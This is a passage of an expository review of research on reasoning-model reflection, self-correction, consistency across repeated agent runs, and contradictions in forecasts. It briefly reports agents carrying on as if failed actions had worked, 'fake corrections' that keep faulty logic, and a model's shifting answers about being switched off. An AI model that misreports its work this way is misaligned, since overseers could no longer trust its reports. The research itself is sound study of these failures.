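The 2% figure understates what reflection can do, because most first answers were already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Further thinking would therefore have corrected a net one in five or so of the wrong first answers. On AIME 2025, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Part of the loss may have occurred because the small model that detected the first answer stopped some chains too soon. Developers have to weigh the loss against a 30% saving in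 tokens.

Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out any revision before the first answer. If a model goes back and corrects a wrong step halfway through a solution, they count this as part of the first try. They therefore measured how often a model changes a completed answer, and some of the accuracy of first answers may come from backtracking.

To find out what reflective examples teach, researchers trained two small models on chains of thought cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest chains scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from more accurate first answers. Including more chains that corrected a wrong answer didn't help. Whatever the proportion of such chains, the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.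 In two other models, reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

Tsui's training helped a small model recover from errors, but this need not contradict Kang and colleagues' finding. Tsui planted many of those errors in the model's working, before any final answer, and Kang and colleagues did not count revisions made at that stage.

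A more recent method uses a separate reflection step only during training. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task, learns the outcome and writes itself a few points of advice. It then attempts the task without the advice, and training rewards each token according to how much the advice would raise the probability that the same model gives it. If the advice raises a token's probability from 20% to 40%, for example, the reward before averaging is ln 2, or about 0.69. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and completed 76.8% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, and Liu and colleagues report that it did better than models trained with SCoRe.

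### The Forest of Errors

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (April 2026) argued in *FoE* (Forest of Errors) that a reasoning model's later solutions are often worse than its first. They compared first and later solutions from five models, excluding cases where both were right. On AIME 2025, the first solution was right and the later ones wrong in 13% to 19% of the remaining cases, while the reverse was true in 4% to 7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 14% to 21% and 1% to 3%. In the rest, both were wrong.

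To explain the difference, they mapped how one error leads to another. A language model first lists the errors in a chain of thought in order. For each error, a model then works backwards through the earlier ones and rates how likely each is to have caused it, from 1 to 5. The nearest earlier error that reaches a set score becomes its parent. An error without a parent is the root of a new tree, and the trees together make up the forest.

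Suppose a model misreads "at least three" as "exactly three", chooses the wrong formula as a result, and calculates a wrong total. The misreading is the root error, the formula is its child, and the total is its grandchild. Correcting only the total leaves a formula that will produce more wrong totals. When Jiang and colleagues corrected errors by hand at different levels, new errors kept appearing until they corrected the root. Correcting the root slowed the growth in errors even when it had already led to others.

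Jiang and colleagues argue that errors accumulate as reasoning gets longer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, and its later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each. In one model, reflection also became 62.5% less frequent between the first solution and the last, and it more often stopped before finishing.

The error counts seem too high to take literally. They imply roughly 49 errors in an average first solution, yet Kang and colleagues measured the same model's accuracy on that competition at 70.8%. Many of the errors must be slips that did not affect the answer or that the model soon corrected. The comparison between first and later solutions is more informative than the totals, as long as the marking was equally strict for both.

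Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models could remove errors by reflecting. They inserted a prompt that pointed out an error from early in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, then sorted the responses into three kinds. True corrections fixed the error, refusals denied it or left it in place, and fake corrections changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

| Where the model received the prompt | True correction | Fake correction | Refusal |
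|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

These figures cover only cases where someone has pointed out an error, so they don't show how often fake corrections arise unprompted. But they suggest that early errors become very hard to remove once the model has built a whole solution on them. Fake correction is also a form of inconsistency, because the later steps don't reflect the change stated in the text. Claudius's return to discount codes looks similar, although nobody knows whether the cause was the same.

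Jiang and colleagues propose intervening in the first solution at points where the model is unusually uncertain about its next words, and cutting off the later solutions. They report accuracy gains of up to 19.0% with 37.7% to 70.4% fewer tokens.

Kang and colleagues' results make it harder to justify cutting off later solutions. Qwen3-8B gained 5.8 points on AIME 2025 by continuing past its first answer, even though in Jiang and colleagues' comparison its later solutions introduced an error after a correct first solution almost three times as often as they corrected a wrong one. This may be because a model doesn't have to submit its last solution. After writing three, it can still choose the first, and agreement between them may help it decide.

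### When finding an early error saves effort

If correcting a root error prevents the errors that would follow from it, a model should benefit most from reflection that finds the earliest mistake. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) prove a version of this in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. They study in-context search, in which a model makes an attempt, criticises it and tries again with the failed attempts still in its context. They compare the number of attempts this takes with the number needed when the model starts afresh each time.

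Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and at each step the model picks at random between one right and one wrong option. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so it would need about a million independent attempts on average. If the model instead finds its first wrong step after every failure and never takes it again, it needs at most 21 attempts, because there are only 20 points where it can leave the correct path.

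Finding a later error helps much less, because it rules out only a few of the solutions that share the same early mistake. Wolf and colleagues show that if reflection on an *n*-step solution finds errors only in the second half until it has eliminated all of them, the first step is no more likely to be right for 2^(*n*/2) attempts. With 20 steps, that is 1,024.

Real models don't find the first error every time or avoid it perfectly afterwards. In the theory, each time the model flags a step as wrong, the odds of taking it again fall by a factor of *e*^−η. The number of attempts needed is then at most of the order of

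*nWm* + (*nW* / *p*η) log(1/γ) + (1/*p*²) log(1/δ),

apart from further logarithmic factors. Here *W* is the largest number of options at any step, and *p* is the chance that reflection picks out the earliest error once the model has already made it *m* times. The smallest chance of choosing a right next step is γ, and δ is the acceptable chance of overall failure. The bound grows in proportion to *n*, whereas the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially.

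The result depends on several assumptions:

- On the correct path, the model always has some chance of taking a right next step. If it lacks the necessary idea altogether, no amount of searching will help.
- Reflection sometimes identifies the earliest error. It doesn't have to succeed often, but if it is off by up to Δ steps, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with Δ.
- The model becomes less likely to repeat a step that it has flagged.
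- It never resumes from a point beyond a flagged step.

Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models return to approaches they have already rejected, and they attribute many unsuccessful chains of thought to these loops. An agent could avoid this by keeping a written record. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes an agent that stores the states it has visited and its dead ends in separate files.

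The theorem also counts attempts only until the first right solution, as if the model would recognise it and stop. This gives the model some of the help that an oracle label would. A real model might reject the right solution and continue to a wrong one, a danger that Jiang and colleagues describe.

Wolf and colleagues tested the assumption about early errors by inserting a single error into chains of arithmetic and solutions to equations, then asking a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the earliest wrong step. They measured the delay, the number of steps between the inserted error and the step the model named. The delay was zero in what they call a non-trivial share of cases, and long delays were rare. These results are encouraging, but a single planted error in a simple calculation is probably easier to locate than a false assumption in a long argument. GPT-4 often failed to locate the naturally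 occurring mistakes in Tyen and colleagues' test.

Wolf and colleagues also had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model work on AIME 2025 problems. About every 1,000 tokens, they estimated its chance of reaching the right answer if it continued from there. In successful chains, most self-corrections changed this chance only slightly and some lowered it, but a few raised it greatly. This could explain why Kang and colleagues found that reflection was often unproductive but that cutting it off lowered accuracy.

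### Revising plans

In planning problems, researchers can directly compare a model's review of its own plan with a perfect review, because a program can simulate the plan and check whether it works. These problems also test consistency between steps. *PlanningBench* (2026) notes that plans often fail because their parts don't fit together, even when the model has understood the task.

Much of this research uses Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but uses misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action, so that a model can't rely on what it knows about real blocks.

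The most recent results for self-critique are much better than the early ones. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, check it and try again, for up to ten rounds. Its accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with a vote over five critiques in each round. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had earlier tested a similar loop with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. The table compares the two experiments. The sound verifier is a program that checks plans without error.

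| Model and method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one plan | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4, own critique | 55% | 0% |
| GPT-4, sound verifier | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one plan | 49.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, own critique | 85.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, own critique with vote | 89.3% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, sound verifier | 91.5% | 37.3% |

With the vote, Gemini's own critique was about as useful as the sound verifier. On Mystery Blocksworld, most problems remained unsolved even with a perfect check, so the remaining difficulty was producing a valid plan.

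Both the model and the critique prompt contribute to the improvement. Bohnet and colleagues told the critic to look up each action's conditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. On larger problems, this raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4% when they left the domain's rules out of the prompt, 64.0% when they also removed the numbered instructions, and 57.5% with only a general request to verify the plan, hardly better than with no critique. The useful prompts had the critic simulate the plan, which requires careful tracking of the state but no insight into how to solve the problem.

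GPT-4 was a much less reliable critic. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that 45 runs ended with a wrong plan and that GPT-4 had accepted 38 of those plans. But a run ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so this count leaves out wrong plans that it rejected and replaced. When Stechly and colleagues had it judge 500 Blocksworld plans, it accepted only 19% of the wrong ones. Even that rate is high in a loop, because if GPT-4's judgments are independent, a run that produces five wrong plans in a row has about a 64% chance of stopping at one of them.

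Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that self-critique appeared to reduce performance, but they were comparing it with a sound verifier. In their experiment, GPT-4's self-critique raised accuracy from 40% to 55% compared with generating a single plan. Self-critique lowered accuracy on other tasks. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct solutions, and accuracy fell from 16% to 2%.

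Stechly and colleagues also tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. GPT-4 solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems when it wrote up to 15 fresh plans and the sound verifier picked out a valid one. Telling it the first error in each failed plan raised this to 87%. The same kind of feedback didn't help in graph colouring, where GPT-4 scored 40% with fresh attempts and 37% when told the first error.

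All of these experiments prompted models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Some newer projects train models on planning problems. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), for example, describes a method for teaching models to recover from failed searches, using Blocksworld problems with up to 12 blocks and plans of up to 39 actions. Checking every plan exactly provides the kind of reward from which R1-Zero learned to revise.

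### Whether "models cannot self-correct" still holds

In 2023, Huang and colleagues prompted existing models to review finished answers and concluded that language models could not yet self-correct their reasoning. This is no longer true as a general claim. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11 points when it revised its answers without outside feedback, but after SCoRe training it gained 4 under the same two-attempt procedure. DeepSeek's mathematical model also learned to find real gaps in its own proofs. Gemini's results on Blocksworld show that training isn't always necessary.

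The claim is better supported when a model is simply asked to look again and has no easier way to check its answer than solving the problem a second time. Recent experiments by Tao and colleagues support this. Bohnet and colleagues also found that a general request to verify a plan achieved almost nothing, even in a task where self-correction can work.

When a model learns to revise during training, it is harder to tell how much of its improvement comes from correcting mistakes and how much from better first answers. The difference hardly matters to a user with a single mathematics problem. It matters more for an agent that works for weeks, because its notes may already contain a mistake when it begins a new task, and a better first attempt at that task won't remove the mistake. SCoRe and R1-Zero both used training problems with checkable answers, and neither experiment tested whether a model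 would notice that a discount offered today contradicts a policy set last week.

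## Whether repeated runs come to agree

A shop that uses an agent for refunds needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. Training and outside feedback can raise an agent's average success rate, but an agent with a high average may still fail unpredictably on tasks it has completed before.

### The chance that every attempt succeeds

Researchers often run an agent several times on each task and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 set of simulated customer service tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k is *pᵏ* (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026).

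An agent that solves each task 80% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. Both agents average 80%, and the first scores higher on pass@8, at nearly 100% compared with 80%.

Researchers estimate pass^k by taking every group of *k* attempts at a task and calculating the share in which all *k* succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three out of five attempts, only one of the ten possible groups of three contains all three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. Pass@3 is 100%, because every group contains at least one success. Researchers then have to average the estimates over tasks, because raising the overall success rate to the power *k* would treat every task as equally hard. For the same reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates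 variation between runs of one task from differences between tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order. A program checked whether the right records had changed and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts (its pass^20), so most of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Kimi K3's success rate was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% in all 20 attempts.

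Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by their most visible symptom. On average, 80% involved trouble with tools, where agents failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful search and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Better recovery should therefore make these agents more consistent as well as more accurate, although the most visible symptom is not always the cause of a failure.

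Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores. Averages can also hide changes on individual tasks that cancel out. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the average score hardly moved across repeated runs of 50 benchmark tasks, but of the 24 tasks that agents passed at least once, they passed only 12 on every run.

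An agent can have a low pass^k without being erratic. One that fails every time has a pass^k of zero but is perfectly consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of these tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the same failures recurred across attempts, so more attempts would not have helped much.

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeated runs with their outcome consistency score, which counts reliable failure as consistent. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Where a model allowed it, they always picked the most probable token, so sampling did not cause the remaining variation. Outcome consistency was still low for all the models, and overall reliability improved much less over that period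 than accuracy did. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The way consistency is scored may also contribute, because a small model that always fails a task scores 1, while a larger model that solves it half the time scores 0. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

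### When agents can test and revise their work

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) compared six models with and without a chance to revise their work. The 17 tasks required programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The models first wrote each program in a single response. They then worked as agents that could run their code, see the results and revise it before submitting. Each model attempted each task five times in each setting, and the agent setting used two versions of the surrounding software, SimpleAgent and OpenHands.

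For Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent raised pass@3 from 90.6% to 96.5% and pass^3 from 65.9% to 77.1%. Across all six models, the number of successful attempts changed in about half of the 102 combinations of model and task.

| Change from a single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| From no successes to at least one | 10 | 9 |
| From some successes to more | 31 | 22 |
| From some successes to fewer | 11 | 13 |
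| From some successes to none | 1 | 5 |

A gain in accuracy sometimes made a model less consistent. On one task, Claude Opus 5 went from no successes to two out of five with SimpleAgent, but its outcome consistency fell from 1 to 0.04 and its pass^3 stayed at zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from no successes to five out of five on another task, so it was fully consistent before and after. GPT-5.6 Luna solved a task on vibrating structures in all five single responses, but submitted a wrong program every time as an agent with OpenHands.

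Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted a program that later proved wrong. In 73% of them the agent's own tests covered too little, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the program. To make such shared errors less likely, the researchers split the work between two agents. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code and decided when to submit. This arrangement reached a pass^3 of 88.8%, the highest in the study. Some of the improvement may come from the models, however, because the arrangement used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had also been the best or joint second-best at writing a program in a single response.

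These agents received test results, extra computation and an opportunity to revise all at once, so the experiment can't show how much reflection contributed. Wolf and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect. They had a model answer a question, added the word "Wait" so that it would reflect, and then had it answer again. After each round they sampled 20 continuations to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. In some cases none of the 20 were right at first and nearly all were right a few rounds later. In others, reflection lowered the chance or left it unchanged.

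All 20 continuations came from the same chain of thought, so they could agree with one another even if separate runs did not. Continuations of one run might consistently reach the right answer, while those of another consistently reached a wrong one. Reflection would then have made answers more consistent within each run without making separate runs more likely to agree.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

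Pass^k shows how often an agent fails to repeat a success. It does not show whether the failures resemble one another. In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, addressed this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average output and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of its outputs from their average. Suppose an agent should price a drink at $10, but two runs give $12 and two give $14. The average is $13, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. Each price is $1 from the average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 10, and most of it comes from the agent repeatedly pricing the drink too high. An agent that alternated between $6 and $14 would have no bias and a variance of 16, so all its error would come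 from variation between runs.

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when every run makes the same error and 1 when the average output has no error. The next table shows how two kinds of improvement affect it.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Average of four independent runs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
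| Smaller bias, same variance | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Both changes make the model more accurate, but one raises error-incoherence and the other lowers it. If a review only corrected a false rule shared by every run, error-incoherence would therefore rise even though the runs varied no more than before.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the split designed for probabilities:

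average of −log *f*(right answer) = *D*(*y*, *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄*, *f*)

Here *f* is the set of probabilities that one run gives to the options, and *f̄* is a kind of average of *f* over all runs. *y* is the correct answer, with 100% on the right option. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

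The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models on four kinds of task:

- the science questions in GPQA
- MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software
- questions about a model's attitudes to safety matters, such as being switched off

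The GPQA and MMLU samples used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so their variance includes sensitivity to those examples as well as sampling. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of a task's software tests each run passed. For safety questions without answer options, they converted the written answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and measured how widely these were spread. In one multiple-choice example, chosen because its answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected in almost every sample.

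### Errors vary more where reasoning is longer

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions an agent took. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result.

To hold difficulty constant, the researchers divided the samples for each GPQA question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual, and divided the SWE-bench runs by number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer ones.

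This still does not show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument could do so for several. Any model's short chains of reasoning would then tend to agree, and its long ones would tend to differ. Comparing short and long samples for the same question can't rule this out, because the question itself limits which arguments are possible at each length. A model may also write more because it is already undecided between two answers. In either case, forcing the model to stop sooner would not necessarily make its answers agree.

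### Larger reasoning budgets have a small opposite effect

Developers can also limit how much a model reasons by setting a reasoning budget. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in o3-mini and o4-mini, but not in Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference between long and short chains at a fixed budget.

The two results are compatible. A larger budget allows more reasoning on every question, while the split compares chains that happened to be long with chains that happened to be short. Similarly, a hospital might find that longer appointments improve diagnosis, even though the appointments that overrun have the most uncertain diagnoses.

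Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets probably help by allowing more backtracking and error correction, which reasoning models can learn when rewarded for right answers. The commercial models' full reasoning was not available, so they tested this only in part, by counting how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's chains relative to their length. On GPQA, the frequency of "Wait" had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, questions with more frequent "Waits" had higher error-incoherence, which they suggest might be a sign of overcautious self-review.

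This is weak evidence against backtracking as the explanation. A model may write "Wait" more often because a question is hard. The word can also introduce a useful correction, a needless check or a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and counting it doesn't distinguish these cases. The test also used different models from those in the budget experiment.

### Averaging several runs

Averaging had a much clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 and compared the groups. Variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell too. Like majority voting, averaging doesn't remove a mistake that occurs in every run.

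The researchers expect other forms of error correction to reduce variance in a similar way. For self-correction, this depends on how independent the successive attempts are. If the outputs have variance σ² and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*E*).

If a single output has a variance of 0.20, the average of four independent outputs has a variance of 0.05. If the outputs have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average only falls to 0.125, and it stays above 0.10 however many outputs are added. Four revisions of one draft may well be correlated because each inherits something from that draft. The agent also usually keeps only the last revision instead of averaging all four, so even this smaller reduction isn't guaranteed.

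Averaging is also hard to apply to actions. An agent can average four estimates of tomorrow's sales, but it can't average a decision to refund a customer with a decision to refuse. It could still generate several plans before acting and choose one, if there is a way to compare them.

### Whether error-incoherence is incoherence

The name "error-incoherence" suggests an agent that contradicts itself or works against its own goals, but critics objected that the measure is narrower. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, however small the total error is. If bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.0009, error-incoherence is 0.9, even though the model almost always does what it should. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

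Error-incoherence also tends to rise with accuracy. On a single software test that an agent passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*, so it is 0.9 for an agent that passes 90% of the time and 0.1 for one that passes 10% of the time. The two agents' results vary equally, and both have an outcome consistency of 0.64 on Rabanser and colleagues' measure.

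In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues identified the same problem in the multiple-choice version. They used Hägele and colleagues' code to score made-up models. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine had an error-incoherence of 1.000. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once scored 0.125, and one that spreads its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940.

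Graham and colleagues show that, over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of 100 questions and usually answers the other 60 correctly, but gets them wrong in 20% of runs. On average, 12 answers in each run differ from the usual one and 52 are wrong, so the ratio is 0.23. Now suppose a larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only 5 questions and gets the other 95 wrong in 10% of runs. On average, 9.5 of its answers differ from the usual one and 14.5 are wrong, so the ratio is 0.66. The larger model is more accurate and changes its answers less, yet its error-incoherence is almost three times as high.

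This matters most for Hägele and colleagues' claim about model size. They reported that larger models' errors were often less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on hard ones, though the second trend was noisy. Graham and colleagues examined the hardest fifth of MMLU with four other measures, including how often two samples disagree. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the largest models answered these questions more consistently.

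The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain this way. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. Lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose on these questions.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In their revised blog post, they refer to incoherence in errors and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They conceded in the online discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. It can also refer to how many errors a model makes, or to whether the errors within one run resemble each other, and they had studied neither. They maintained that the kind of error matters separately from the amount, because a model that errs differently each time is not consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In the revised post, they still treat the results as evidence that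 future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They also note that the method needs a known target, which open-ended goals often lack.

Graham and colleagues add that a model's answers can vary without being incoherent, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, and sampled each model 20 times on each. Another model grouped the answers, putting two in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The test deliberately catches only glaring contradictions, so this figure does not establish that the models are coherent in general.

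Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of its identity and averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When the researchers added written reasoning to its training examples, the average fell to about 1.9. Its accuracy on school mathematics also rose from 78% to 93%, so the reasoning may have helped by limiting the general damage from the training.

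### An experiment that would isolate reflection

To isolate the effect of reflection on consistency, researchers could save many drafts of an answer to the same question and have the model revise each one several times. For comparison, the model would write fresh answers with the same amount of computation but without seeing a draft. Tao and colleagues compared revised and fresh answers in a similar way, but mainly for accuracy.

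The repeated revisions are necessary because different kinds of review can look identical if you see only the final answers. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are right. The table compares a review that keeps every draft, one that ignores the draft and answers again from scratch, and one that keeps 95% of right drafts right and corrects 55% of wrong ones. Two answers count as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong.

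| Review | Final answers right | Two separate runs agree | Two revisions of one draft agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every draft | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Answers afresh | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Corrects some drafts | 79% | 66.8% | 74.5% |

The first two reviews have the same accuracy and the same agreement between runs. Only the last column shows that one keeps the differences between drafts while the other replaces them with new ones. The third review makes separate runs agree more often by correcting wrong drafts. Researchers would also need to record the answers themselves, since two wrong answers can differ.

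It is hard to vary the amount of reflection within a reasoning model's chain of thought. *ReflCtrl* (2025) describes a way to turn reflection up or down by altering a model's internal activity. In one small model, a moderate setting removed 76% of the reflective text but also 39% of the rest. An experiment would therefore need a comparison group whose chains of thought were shortened by the same amount without targeting reflection.

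A study of whether repeated runs agree would also have to measure agreement on each question, because total accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. In the *ReflCtrl* experiments, total accuracy over ten runs had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right would have a similar standard deviation, about 0.95 points, yet on average one run would be right and another wrong on 18% of the questions.

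An experiment on agents should vary reflection and outside feedback separately. In some runs the agent could revise its work without seeing test results, in others it could revise after seeing them, and in a third group it would use the same amount of computation on independent attempts. Every run must start from an identical copy of the environment, which a real shop could not provide.

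## Contradictions between a model's answers

An agent can give the same answers in every run and still contradict itself from one question to the next. Suppose an agent gives a delivery a 60% chance of arriving on Friday and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance of not arriving then. By those estimates, $0.60 is a fair price for a bet that returns $1 if the delivery arrives on Friday, and $0.55 is a fair price for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. If the agent buys both bets at those prices, it spends $1.15 and gets back $1, so it loses $0.15 whether or not the delivery arrives.

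Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can construct one exactly when a set of probabilities is incoherent. Preference cycles expose an agent to a similar loss through trades. If two forecasts together guarantee a loss, at least one of them is wrong, but the loss doesn't show which one. Contradictions are therefore much easier to detect than to repair well.

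### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Nobody can grade a forecast about 2028 until then, but anyone can compare it with related forecasts today. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten checks of this kind. Four of them are:

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability |
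| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

They score each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee against the forecasts, using a logarithmic rule that treats contradictions near 0% and 100% as more serious. For an event with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, the score is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

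A pair of forecasts fails if it scores 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. The delivery forecasts score 0.023, so they fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and the paraphrase check on 56%.

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the relationship varied with the check and the set of questions. On one set, the correlation with forecasting error was 0.92 for violations of the conditional check and 0.60 for violations of the negation check. On a second set, drawn from news articles, the correlation for the negation check was −0.36.

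### Adjusting forecasts until they agree

Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that corrects its own contradictions. It writes a related question, such as the negation, and gets probabilities for both questions from the underlying model. It calculates the consistent pair of probabilities that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the original pair, and returns the adjusted probability for the question it was asked. The delivery forecasts of 60% and 55% become 52.6% and 47.4%.

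Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them consistent across negations, paraphrases, or both. Each repair reduced the kinds of contradiction it targeted, but they found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on consistency checks they had not targeted.

Accuracy didn't improve partly because the adjustment guarantees a better score only for the forecasts as a set, whatever the outcome. A single forecast can still get worse. If the delivery arrives, the agent's forecast of arrival has moved the wrong way, from 60% to 52.6%, while its forecast of non-arrival has improved by more. An agent that needed only the forecast of arrival would have done better without the adjustment. A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, though it fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50%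 is 25%, not 50%.

### When the model sees the related questions together

Later studies differ on how often models contradict themselves. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models correctly handled forecasts about mutually exclusive or nested events. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found contradictions in all 15 models they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range.

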